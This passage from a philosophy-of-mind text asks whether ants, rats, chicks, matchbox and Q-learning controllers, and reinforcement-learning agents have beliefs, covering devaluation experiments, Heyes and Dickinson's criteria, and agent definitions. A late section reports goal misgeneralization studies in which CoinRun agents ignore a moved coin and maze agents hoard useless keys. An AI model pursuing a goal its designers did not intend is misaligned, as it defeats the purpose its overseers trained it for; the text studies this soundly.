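An ant can also use its stored home vector in reverse to go back to the food, sometimes days later. Collett and colleagues found evidence that one stored state serves both journeys. They made ants walk out along one channel, then carried them to the start of a second channel that ran in a different direction and let them return along it. After several days of this, ants on open ground headed home in a direction between those of the two channels, and ants leaving the nest headed almost exactly the opposite way. If the ants had a separate memory for each journey, we would expect each direction to match its own channel.

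Ants can also head from one feeding place to another. Voegeli and colleagues trained ants to visit two feeders, A and B, about 4 metres apart, through separate channels from the nest. They then removed the food and let each ant into a new channel that ran from A towards B in one direction and away from B in the other. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on B's side, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Ants that knew only feeder A split 8 to 9. The channel walls also hid part of the sky, which shifts the ants' compass by a known amount, and the ants searched closer to where the shifted compass would place B than to where B was.

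The ants searched with a bias towards B rather than running straight there, but even this suggests that they can do a little of what Carruthers doubted that bees could do. They may not need an extra belief about how A relates to B, because a subtraction is enough. Let P be the ant's record of its own position, measured from the nest, and G the position of the place it is heading for. On the simplest account, the ant runs the distance and direction given by G − P. G is zero when the ant heads home and B's position when it heads for B, wherever it starts. Collett and colleagues also treat the comparison as a subtraction, but in their model the ant sets P back to zero before it leaves the feeder, as well as at the nest. The stored position of the feeder then serves as G on both journeys, and the ant's compass turns through 180 degrees at each reset.

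On either account, and whatever G is, the run ends in the right place only if the ant is at P, measured from wherever it last reset its total. So by Whyte's formula, P has the content that the ant is there. An ant uses P to get food and to get home, which are different kinds of outcome, whereas the settings on a thermostat's dial are all desires for some temperature. But a person can do much more than an ant with the knowledge of where she is.

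The third reason is that the vector also affects which smells an ant will follow. Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026), in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, released ants half a metre downwind of their own nest, in the plume of carbon dioxide it gives off. Ants whose vector still placed home 10 metres away ignored the plume more than 90% of the time, while 97% of those that had run their whole vector followed it. Other ants had run their whole vector and then, while searching, wandered 10 metres from where they expected the nest. This gave them a new 10-metre vector, but 70% of them followed the plume. So the same stored distance has a different effect depending on what the ant is doing, which is some evidence of decoupling, unless the ant keeps two separate vectors.

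Ignoring the plume usually makes sense, because every nest gives off carbon dioxide and the residents of other nests attack strangers. When the researchers released searching ants near a foreign nest, a third of them went in. But an ant follows its vector even when there is overwhelming evidence that it is already home. Voegeli and colleagues describe how an ant carried from a feeder to the entrance of its own nest hurries away in the direction that would have led home from the feeder, despite the right smell, the right small landmarks and nestmates running in and out.

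Nanay holds that a belief has to give way to other evidence, as it would in someone who thought that home was a mile off and then found herself at her own front door. By that standard, the vector of *Cataglyphis* isn't a belief, but an African relative comes closer to meeting it. In *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing*, researchers moved ants half a metre to one side of a feeder close to their nest. The ants set off towards where the nest would have been if they hadn't been moved, but after about half a metre their paths curved round to the real one.

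## Rats pressing levers: telling a belief from a habit

A desert ant that runs away from its own nest because its home vector points that way isn't responding to what running will achieve. Psychologists can test whether an animal acts because of what it expects the action to achieve, usually by studying a rat that presses a lever for food. The rat may press because it believes that pressing produces food and it wants the food. Or the food it earned earlier may have strengthened a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that it now presses whenever it sees the lever, much as people reach for the light switch in a room where the bulb has gone. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if it depends on the belief and the desire, and a habit if it depends only on the connection.

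The rat presses the lever whether it is pursuing a goal or acting from habit. To tell which, as with the animal choosing among four cups, the experimenter has to change something that would matter to a goal-directed rat but not to one acting from habit.

### The outcome devaluation experiment

The standard method is to change how much the rat wants the food.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers sugar pellets.
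2. With the lever out of reach, the experimenter lets the rat eat pellets and then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few rounds of this, the rat eats far fewer pellets.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers anything.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the first results of this kind in 1981. Their comparison rats also ate pellets and fell ill, but at separate times, so they did not turn against the pellets. In the final test, the rats that had turned against the pellets pressed the lever less than the comparison rats.

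The last step must be run without food. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* (2022) explains that a rat that still earned pellets could learn about their new value during the test itself. It would press, taste something disgusting and press less. Without pellets, the rat can adjust its pressing to the new value only by combining what it learned at the lever, that pressing produces pellets, with what it learned elsewhere, that pellets are now nasty. Nothing unpleasant ever followed a press, so a mere connection between the lever and pressing should be as strong as before.

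A rat that refuses the pellets is much like Ramsey's chicken with its caterpillars. The reduced pressing is better evidence of belief, because pressing never made the rat ill. Success semantics also gives the right result for the comparison rats. They want pellets and press the lever, but the experimenter has disconnected it, so their presses fail and their belief that pressing produces pellets is false.

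### Does practice turn an action into a habit?

In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less once the pellets were devalued, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing regardless. This result became a standard part of the theory of habits, and *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes it as repeatedly replicated in animals and people.

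The evidence is more mixed than that. The effect appeared in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* (2021), where mice kept pressing for a devalued reward after long training. But a 2019 review, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, points out that in many studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had pressed for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed much less if they had just been drinking it. Other researchers found insensitivity much sooner than Adams's result would suggest. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), the arrival of the lever signalled the start of each trial, and rats that were sensitive to devaluation after one session became insensitive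 within a few more. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found rats that were insensitive early and late in training but sensitive in the middle.

The human evidence rests mostly on one experiment. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys to earn two snacks, then fed them one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while people with three days pressed as before. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) lists three studies that failed to replicate this result. In two of them most people kept pressing even after one day of training, and some researchers concluded that the task produces habits very quickly.

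Vázquez-Millán and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. People knew they would get the snacks at the end and would not have to eat them at once, so someone who was full might still want some for later. The team repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money as the reward, and devalued one reward by making it cost the students money. Training for three days rather than one made no difference, and most students stopped pressing for the devalued reward. The devaluation tended to have worked less well on those who kept pressing.

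An animal or person who goes on pressing may have a habit, or may still want the reward. A drop in pressing is easier to interpret, provided that the change in the reward's value can't have reduced pressing in some other way.

### Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson, both psychologists, turned this research into a rule in "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990). They argued that we may explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show that it meets two criteria:

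- the belief criterion, that the action depends on the animal's knowledge that it causes a certain outcome;
- the desire criterion, that the action depends on the present value of that outcome to the animal.

An action can pass the devaluation test for desire without meeting the belief criterion. Hurley's *Making sense of animals* gives the example of rats that approach the place where food usually arrives. They approach less if the food has become nauseating, but they go on approaching under an omission schedule, in which approaching cancels the food. Their approach depends on what the food is worth to them, but not on whether approaching gets it.

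A thermostat stops heating when you turn down its dial, much as a rat stops approaching food it no longer wants. But if someone wires it to a cooler instead of a heater, it will switch the cooler on when the room is cold and leave it on as the room gets colder. Nothing in the thermostat registers what its action causes, so it fails the belief criterion however many settings its dial has.

People usually press less when pressing starts to make a reward less likely. In the three experiments of *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People with three days of practice reduced their pressing as much as people with less practice.

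### Chicks that had to walk away from their food

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) built a runway in which walking towards food didn't bring a chick closer to it. He taught forty hungry chicks, a few days old, to eat from a cup. Then, whenever the chick moved, a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick.

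Suppose the cup starts d centimetres away and the chick walks x centimetres towards it. The cup moves 2x centimetres away, so the gap grows to d + x. If the chick walks d centimetres the other way, the cup follows at double speed and catches up. For the remaining chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so the gap shrank to d − x/2 and they could reach the cup by walking twice the original distance.

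Each chick had ten one-minute trials a day for ten days. In one version only the cup moved, and in the other the walls around the chick moved with the cup.

| What moved | Cup moved half as far as the chick | Cup moved twice as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup | 99% of trials successful | 35% |
| Cup and walls | 94% | 22% |

When Hershberger turned the motor off, every group reached the cup at least 96% of the time, so the failing chicks were neither weak nor uninterested. He concluded that a chick approaches food through a feedback loop, moving so that the cup looks larger. Because his runway reversed the effect of each movement, the chick's attempts to get closer took it farther from the food, just as the miswired thermostat pushes the room farther from its set temperature. Heyes and Dickinson take the failure to show that simple approach doesn't meet the belief criterion.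 If the chicks approached because they believed that approaching would get them food, a hundred trials should have taught them otherwise.

The conclusion is reasonable for these chicks, but it concerns what controls their steps, not everything they believe. Suppose a bicycle's steering is geared so that turning the handlebars left turns the wheel right. A rider who knows exactly how the steering works will probably still fall off, because her trained reactions don't use what she knows. The chicks were also very young and had barely walked anywhere else.

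Chick No. 3 did much better than the rest. He turned to face the side wall, stretched his neck and sidestepped until a piece of glitter tape above the cup was directly in front of him, then lowered his head and ate. He succeeded on 54 of his last 60 trials. If he lowered his head too early, he chased the cup like the others but soon went back to sidestepping. Hershberger thought the chick had learned a fixed pattern of movements, with the tape as a signal to stop. The chick may also have learned that sidestepping gets food. Devaluing the food would have been one way to investigate, because he should then have stopped sidestepping if he did it because he wanted the food, but continued if it was a fixed pattern.

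### Allen and Bekoff's objections

In 1995 the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff criticised the two criteria, and Heyes and Dickinson replied. One of their objections was that the chicks still reached the food on about 30% of trials, which Allen and Bekoff suggested might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching produces food.

The geometry of the runway counts against the suggestion that the animals merely fail to notice that holding back works better. Chicks that ran at the cup sometimes snatched a beakful as it moved off, but approaching always widened the gap, so the successful trials mostly rewarded going the other way. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, give a strong answer to the same suggestion using a different case. A pigeon has learned that a small visual signal means food is coming, and it pecks at the signal. The experimenter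 then introduces an omission schedule, so that pecking cancels the food. The bird pecks, gets nothing and gradually stops. Food now follows the signal again, and the pecking comes back. One pigeon went through two full cycles in forty trials. If it had been pecking because it believed that pecking produces food, food that arrived when it had not pecked should have weakened the belief. Instead, that food made it start pecking again.

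Allen and Bekoff also objected that nobody can test a belief in isolation, since a failed test may only mean that the experimenter changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and give an example from Dickinson's work with Gerard Dawson. When a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar solution while hungry, making it thirsty instead affects its pressing only if it has previously drunk the solution, and eaten food pellets, while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this would wrongly conclude from unchanged pressing that the rat was acting out of habit. Heyes and Dickinson present their criteria as a practical guide, not a proof.

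Their remaining disagreement is about evolution. Allen and Bekoff thought the criteria neglect an animal's natural way of life and its history. Heyes and Dickinson reply that natural selection makes behaviour look rational in ordinary conditions whether or not the animal has reasons, so only unusual conditions can reveal whether it does. They add that unless researchers say when explanations by belief are unacceptable, such explanations will also be acceptable for the sunflower that turns to the light and the mimosa that folds its leaves. This is a version of the liberality objection and a good reason to want tests an animal can fail.

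### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Researchers who study learning from reward describe habit and goal-directed action as two ways of choosing. A model-free chooser stores one number per action, based on how rewarding that action has been. A model-based chooser records what each action leads to and works out the action's value when it has to choose.

Suppose a rat can press a lever for pellets or pull a chain for sugar water. During training, the pellets are worth 10 to it and the sugar water 6. The value of the pellets then drops to −5 while the rat is away from the lever.

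| At the start of the test | Lever | Chain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free: stored value | 10 | 6 | lever |
| Model-based: predicted outcome | pellets, now worth −5 | sugar water, worth 6 | chain |

The model-based chooser switches at once. The model-free chooser has the wrong number for the lever, and only pressing the lever can change it. Suppose each press moves the number a tenth of the way towards the reward for that press. In the test every press earns 0, so the number falls from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.90, and the chooser first tries the chain after five presses. A model-free chooser that never fell ill would do the same, so the illness makes no difference to its behaviour. Psychologists treat this result as a sign of habit.

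Animals seem able to choose in both ways, and *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) suggests why practice might shift the balance between them. Working out the consequences of an action takes time. After long training the stored numbers are reliable, so working out the consequences adds too little accuracy to justify the delay, and a delay loses more reward when rewards come quickly. The theory may explain some of the conflicting results. In one experiment from *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), extensively trained rats remained sensitive to devaluation when food became available every 90 seconds on average, but not when it became available every 15 seconds.

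The example also shows why devaluation matters to success semantics. Whyte's formula requires a condition that guarantees success whatever the desire. The record that the lever produces pellets has such a condition, because actions based on it succeed if the lever produces pellets, whether the rat wants pellets or wants to avoid them. The stored 10 combines what the lever produces with how much the rat wants it, so it becomes useless when the rat's desires change. The integral heating controller had the same defect when someone moved its dial. A defender of success semantics can therefore use devaluation as a cut-off without adding anything foreign to the theory.

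A critic can redescribe the model-free chooser as wanting only *reward* and believing that the lever gives a reward of 10. On that description, its desire hasn't changed and it merely has a false belief, so success semantics still counts it as a believer. To resist this, we need a reason to say that the rat wants pellets or sugar water, and not reward in general. The model-based rat gives us one because it separately tracks what it will get, but the model-free chooser doesn't. However, a very simple program could also pass the test. A program with only the two entries "lever, pellets" and "chain, sugar water" and a current value for each would switch at once too. Experimenters can run the same test on trained programs.

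### Belief itself, or beliefs about what actions cause?

Heyes and Dickinson's criteria test for one kind of belief, the belief that an action will bring about a certain result. Most human beliefs, such as the belief that Caesar was murdered or that it is Tuesday, are not of this kind.

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, gives a reason to start with beliefs about means to ends. If an animal calls out because it thinks a predator is near, he argues, it does so because it wants its companions to be safe and thinks calling will make them safe. Only the belief about what calling does connects directly with both the desire and the behaviour, so we can credit the animal with a belief about the predator only through that belief about calling.

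This may well be right about evidence, though Bennett's principle is less plausible as a limit on what an animal can believe. Your mouth waters at a slice of lemon because you expect something sour, not in order to achieve anything, and an omission schedule wouldn't stop it. Similarly, the pigeon's pecking fades when the signal stops predicting food and returns when the signal predicts food again. The bird might believe that food is coming, and peck without believing that pecking helps. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could tell such a case from one in which the cause of the pecking has no content. The best answer is to look for a different action that meets their criteria and depends on the same information. If the signal also led the bird to choose whichever of two keys opened the way to the feeder, and to stop choosing it when full, we would have good reason to think that the bird had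 expected food all along.

The criteria also apply to individual actions rather than to whole animals. In the 2021 study of mice, lever-pressing became insensitive to the reward's value after long training, but the same mice's licking and their checks of the place where the reward arrived stayed sensitive. The mice still had the information that the reward was now unpleasant, but it no longer affected their lever-pressing.

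A rat could pass the tests and still be unable to use its knowledge that the lever produces pellets for anything except getting or avoiding pellets. Hurley argues that animals can have "islands of practical rationality", where they act for reasons of their own in one setting but can't carry those reasons over to another. On this view, acting for reasons doesn't require being able to recombine thoughts freely, as people can. Someone who thinks belief does require this will want a further test.

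Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, thinks scientists should not settle such questions by definition before they experiment. Early chemists identified gold by its colour, density and hardness, and careful comparison of samples later led to an atomic account. Had they defined gold by its colour, they could not have discovered that some yellow metal wasn't gold. Heyes and Dickinson's criteria work well if we treat them the same way, as a means of finding clear cases. A rat that stops pressing for food it has come to dislike, and that would also stop if pressing cancelled the food, is a clear case. An animal that never did anything like this might still have beliefs, but we could learn little from its behaviour about what they were.

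## Controllers trained by reward, from matchboxes to CoinRun

Psychologists have to infer from a rat's lever-pressing what past rewards have changed in its brain, but we can look inside a machine that learns from reward. The easiest one to inspect is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, which played noughts and crosses. Donald Michie built it from matchboxes in 1961 because he had no computer for the job.

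### Beads in matchboxes

*Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes how MENACE played a game. The machine always moved first. Each matchbox had a drawing of one position the machine could face and held beads in a different colour for each possible move.

1. The operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it, so that a V-shaped partition picks out one bead. The bead's colour determines the machine's move.
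2. The opponent replies, and the operator goes to the box for the new position.
3. At the end of the game, the operator adjusts every box used. After a loss, he takes away the bead that came out. After a draw he puts it back with one more of the same colour, and after a win with three more.

The opening box held four beads for each move, and the boxes for later turns held three, two and then one. The opening box therefore had 12 beads, four each for the centre, a corner and a side. If the machine opened in the centre and lost, its chance of opening there next time fell only from 4 in 12 to 3 in 11. A move at the fourth turn had a single bead, so one loss removed it. Michie wanted this difference because a late move is probably more to blame for a defeat than an early one.

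He also treated rotations and reflections of a position as the same position, which by his count left 287 boxes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Machine Learning Explained*, counts 304 boxes, or 2,201 if every rotation and reflection had its own.

*How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play* (Gardner, 1962) describes MENACE's first tournament, in which it played 220 games over two days. Michie won easily at first, but after the twentieth game the machine was drawing consistently. He then tried unsound moves to trap it, which worked until it learned to deal with them, and he gave up after losing eight games out of ten. A perfect player never loses at noughts and crosses, so Michie must have lost those games through his own risky moves.

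Brooks simulated the machine and could not get it to play as well as Michie reported. He trained it for 4,000 games against one of three opponents, then tested it against all three. One opponent played at random, one played perfectly, and one played perfectly except that a quarter of its moves were random.

| Training | Games lost to the random player | Games lost to the perfect player | Games lost to the mixed player |
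|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 76% | 53% |
| Against the random player | 6% | 72% | 30% |
| Against the perfect player | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| Against the mixed player | 2% | 1% | 2% |

The machine therefore learned partly about its opponent. By Ramsey's formula, a box full of lilac beads has a content like "moving to the lilac square does well against whoever I play". After the machine had trained against the random player, this content was often false when the opponent was the perfect player.

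Brooks points out that MENACE has no notion of three in a row. Each box learns about its own position, and nothing passes from one box to another. He also simulated a player that completes a row of three when it can, blocks its opponent's row if it can't, and otherwise moves at random. Without any training, it did about as well against the random player as MENACE did after 4,000 games. A child who knows that three in a row wins can apply this in every position. She can also use it to let her little brother win, whereas MENACE would have to be reset and retrained with the rewards reversed.

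Still, MENACE seems to meet Dretske's requirement that a state come to control behaviour because of what it indicates. Each box is opened only when the board is in a certain position, and its beads change according to the results of moves made in that position. If the operator opened boxes at random, the beads would not come to favour moves that suit the position. So if learning is the cut-off for belief, a chest of matchboxes with an operator who follows simple rules has beliefs, or at least proto-beliefs.

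### A thermostat that learns

The same cut-off gives a stranger result when a machine learns something that we would normally build in. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a standard method for learning from reward. It stores a value Q for each action in each situation. After taking action a in situation s, receiving reward r and arriving in situation s′, it replaces the stored value as follows:

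new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × [highest Q in s′] − Q(s, a))

The learning rate α controls how far each experience moves the stored value, and the discount γ controls how much the value of the next situation counts.

Suppose a controller can tell only whether the room is cold or warm, and can either heat or stay off. It gets a reward of 1 for heating a cold room or staying off in a warm one, and 0 otherwise. All its values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and γ is 0, so future value doesn't count. During training it sometimes picks an action at random, so that it tries everything. The first time it heats a cold room, the value of doing so becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. The second time, it becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. With more practice it approaches 1, and the table ends up like this:

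| | Heat | Stay off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | nearly 1 | 0 |
| Warm | 0 | nearly 1 |

If we stop the training and have the controller always take the action with the higher value, it heats when the room is cold and stays off when it is warm, just like a thermostat from a shop. But by Dretske's requirement, the trained controller has a belief that the room is cold and the shop thermostat doesn't.

The difference need not exist inside the device, because an engineer could type the same four numbers into an identical controller. The two would have the same parts and respond the same way to everything, yet under the learning requirement only one would have beliefs. The swamp chicken raised this problem too, but it was imaginary, while people copy trained software all the time. If a factory trains one controller and copies its table into a thousand others, a defender of the requirement could say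 that the copies inherit their beliefs because their numbers go back to a learning process. But the typed-in numbers also go back to learning, because the engineer learned what they should be, and the same is true of the shop thermostat's wiring.

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, supports the learning cut-off by arguing that agency presupposes control and that systems acquire control by learning. The shop thermostat seems to be a counterexample, since it controls the temperature without having learned to. One could reply that the engineer has control, not the thermostat, but then the factory's copies don't have it either.

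Butlin argues that machine learning systems trained by reward, or reinforcement, are agents, while those trained by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, a trainer supplies the correct output for each example, as with the image classifier that meets Dretske's three conditions. Reinforcement learning responds to the consequences of outputs, so it produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on their later inputs and do well over a whole episode.

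This is a better reason than a bare appeal to learning, but the trained thermostat is an awkward case for it. With γ at 0, the rule ignores everything after the immediate reward, and the reward only marks the right answer, much as a trainer would. If γ were 0.9 instead, the value of the right action would settle at 10 in both situations, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the value of the wrong one at 0.9 × 10 = 9. The right action still has the higher value, so the two controllers behave identically. But if taking account of later effects is what makes something an agent, the second controller has a better claim to be one.

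### Devaluing warmth

We can give the trained thermostat the test that psychologists give to rats. Its owner turns the room into a wine cellar and no longer wants it warm. We switch off the rewards, as the experimenters did, and wait for a cold day. The controller heats the room, because its value for heating a cold room is still nearly 1. The experimenters first taught the rats that the pellets had become bad. We can't teach the controller the same about warmth, because it is a model-free chooser and its table has no entry for warmth.

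Turning down the dial on a shop thermostat stops the heating at once, so a device that never learned anything responds to a change of goal, while the trained controller doesn't. We could train the controller with a dial by giving its table a separate row for each combination of reading and setting. It would then respond to the dial too, but only because it had practised at every setting. The rats that turned against their pellets pressed less without ever having practised pressing for pellets they disliked.

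The other test is to change what the action causes. Suppose someone crosses the wires, so that the command to heat turns the heater off and the command to stay off turns it on. If the controller is still learning, and the value of heating a cold room is 0.75, its next attempt gets no reward and the value drops to 0.375. When it happens to try the other command, that command's value rises from 0 to 0.5, and the controller chooses it from then on. If training has stopped, the controller keeps giving the wrong command.

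### Policies that no longer learn

Developers typically train a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, then stop training it and put it to use. This matters because Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. Suppose the cheese is moved so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse can find this out. The best move is now left, and a mouse that switches is an agent. A rock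 that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Kenton and colleagues consider this an improvement on the method of comparing agents with devices, which judges systems by their behaviour alone. That method might count the rock as an agent because the rock does exactly what a system trying to block the pipe would do. It also has little evidence to use when a system makes only one simple choice.

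Under their definition, a thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat most trained policies the same way. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the fixed policy generally is not. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

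This explains why people disagree about thermostats, since some mean the device alone and others mean the device together with its purpose. It is less helpful for deciding who has beliefs. If we include the thermostat's designers, the system that adapts is a group of people, and their beliefs about heaters and coolers explain the adaptation. If we include the training process, the system that adapts is a rule for changing numbers, and it isn't obvious that the rule believes anything. "Adapt" also leaves open how much time and help a system may have. For example, a person on a bicycle with reversed steering will fall off at first but may be able to ride it after a month.

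A stricter test would require a model of what actions do. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes the essential property of agency to be the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, that is, to represent what would happen if one took a given action. The Q-learning controller fails this test even while it is learning. When someone crosses the wires, it adapts only by learning that a command no longer brings reward.

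Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, also require an agent to model the world and compare the likely results of its actions. They contrast this with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which counts a thermostat as a "simple reflex agent". To the objection that a system could do without a model by looking up the best action in a table, they answer that in any complex setting the table would need an entry for every possible variation. Even ten features with ten possible values each would require ten billion rows. But a system without a table need not predict the results of its actions. A neural network can learn a rule such as "jump when there is a gap ahead", which covers many situations at once.

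### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game used to test networks of this kind. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play it from screen images. The only reward was 10, for getting the coin. A computer generated the levels, so the networks could not succeed by memorising a few of them, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

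The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59% of levels, against 55.5% for a simple baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

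Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Success semantics allows two descriptions of it, depending on what we count as success.

| | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the state that makes the agent run right | "the coin is to the right" | "the end is to the right" |
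| When the coin is behind the agent | false, and the run fails | true, and the run succeeds |

On the first description, the agent wants the coin, as its designers intended, but has a false belief about where it is. On the second, its beliefs are true and it wants something else. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so every run fitted both descriptions. The thermostat whose sensor read two degrees low raised the same difficulty.

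Running right became more likely during training because it led to reward, and the reward depended on the coin. If a level had ended without a coin, reaching the end would have earned nothing. Anyone who identifies the object of a desire by what selection favoured, as Papineau does, should therefore say that the agent wants the coin and is mistaken about where it is.

The agent's present behaviour favours the other description. A person who wanted a coin and wrongly thought it was at the end of a corridor would stop when she saw it on the way. The agent might want the coin but not recognise it, but Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained agents on CoinRun and found evidence that their internal states do not represent the coin at all. If that is right, the false belief would be about something the network doesn't track, and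 our only reason to say it was about coins would be that a program outside the network once gave rewards for them.

Even "the right-hand end" may be the wrong description of the goal. In another test, Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the end wall. Agents that wanted to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but all 114 times an agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going. The agents' goal, if they have one, seems to be to go right. Their training method also uses a critic, which estimates how much reward is to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference to its estimates. The part that chooses the moves goes right regardless. On Whyte's formula, only that part matters once training is over, because the critic no longer affects what the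 agent does.

McGregor and colleagues would not expect a single answer. They interpret a system by imagining an environment for it, and that environment contains both the system's goal and its beliefs, with no clean way to separate them. If the CoinRun agent wanted coins, it would be behaving well in a world where coins are always at the end, and if it wanted to go right, it would be behaving well in the actual world. They consider it a strength of their approach that several interpretations can fit one system.

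We may still be able to favor one interpretation if we specify whether we are interpreting the training process or the finished policy. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. So the training process adapts to where the coins are, as Kenton and colleagues require, while the finished policy runs past them. It makes sense to say that the training aimed at coins but, in the original experiment, produced a policy that aims to the right.

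The theory can still assign some content in this case. Jumping helps the agent if there is an obstacle in front of it, whether it is trying to reach the coin, the wall or somewhere further right. We can therefore say what the network state that makes the agent jump is about without settling what the agent wants. Uncertainty about the goal mainly affects the states that concern where to go.

Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show how a trained policy can treat a means as an end. In a maze with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. They compare this to the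 way people pursue food or love instead of trying to have as many descendants as possible. But Papineau's argument about chocolate depended on people knowing that it doesn't help them reproduce. There is no sign that the agent knows the extra keys are useless, so the comparison is weaker support for the claim that it wants keys than it first seems.

### Could such an agent be well off?

If simple trained agents have beliefs and desires, there may be moral consequences. On a popular theory of wellbeing, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, point out that on Stalnaker's account even a simple agent trained by reward could have beliefs, if it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that help it reach its goals. Stalnaker defines belief and desire together, so the agent would also have desires, which could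 be satisfied or frustrated. They focus mainly on more elaborate systems built around language models. They don't claim to have proved that any AI system has wellbeing, but they think our uncertainty should change how we treat such systems.

On this reasoning, the choice between the two descriptions of the CoinRun agent matters morally. If the agent wants the coin, then running past it is a failure that is bad for the agent, but if it wants to go right, it is doing well. It would be very odd if a network's welfare depended on whether we looked at its training or its behaviour. That might be a reason to doubt that it has any welfare, or to find a better account of what it wants.

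Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss one such account, by the philosopher Chris Heathwood, who distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it and holds that only genuine attraction bears on wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a system might be genuinely attracted to an action only when it arrives at the action by reasoning towards its basic goals, which would exclude rote habit. The trained thermostat would then have no wellbeing, because its table contains no reasoning, and neither would MENACE. The CoinRun agent probably wouldn't either, unless its network does more than turn what is on the screen into a move. On this view, someone could accept that all three have beliefs, as success semantics implies, and still deny that anyone has moral obligations to them.

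## Trained networks that plan: a Sokoban player and language-model agents

A network that learns from reward can do more than turn what is on the screen into a move. The best evidence comes from one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked squares. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced this kind of network in 2019 and found that it behaved as if it planned ahead, although they had given it no model of the game to plan with. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports states inside one such network that seem to be its plans.

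### The game and the network

Their version of Sokoban has an 8-by-8 board with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull a box or push two at once, so one careless push can leave a box stuck in a corner and make the level impossible.

The network earned 1 for each box it pushed onto a target and lost 1 for each box it pushed off one. It earned 10 more when all four boxes were in place and lost 0.01 for each step. After 250 million steps of training on 900,000 levels, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen before. Bush and colleagues call it model-free, which here means only that the designers included no component for predicting what a move would do. The network could still have learned to make such predictions.

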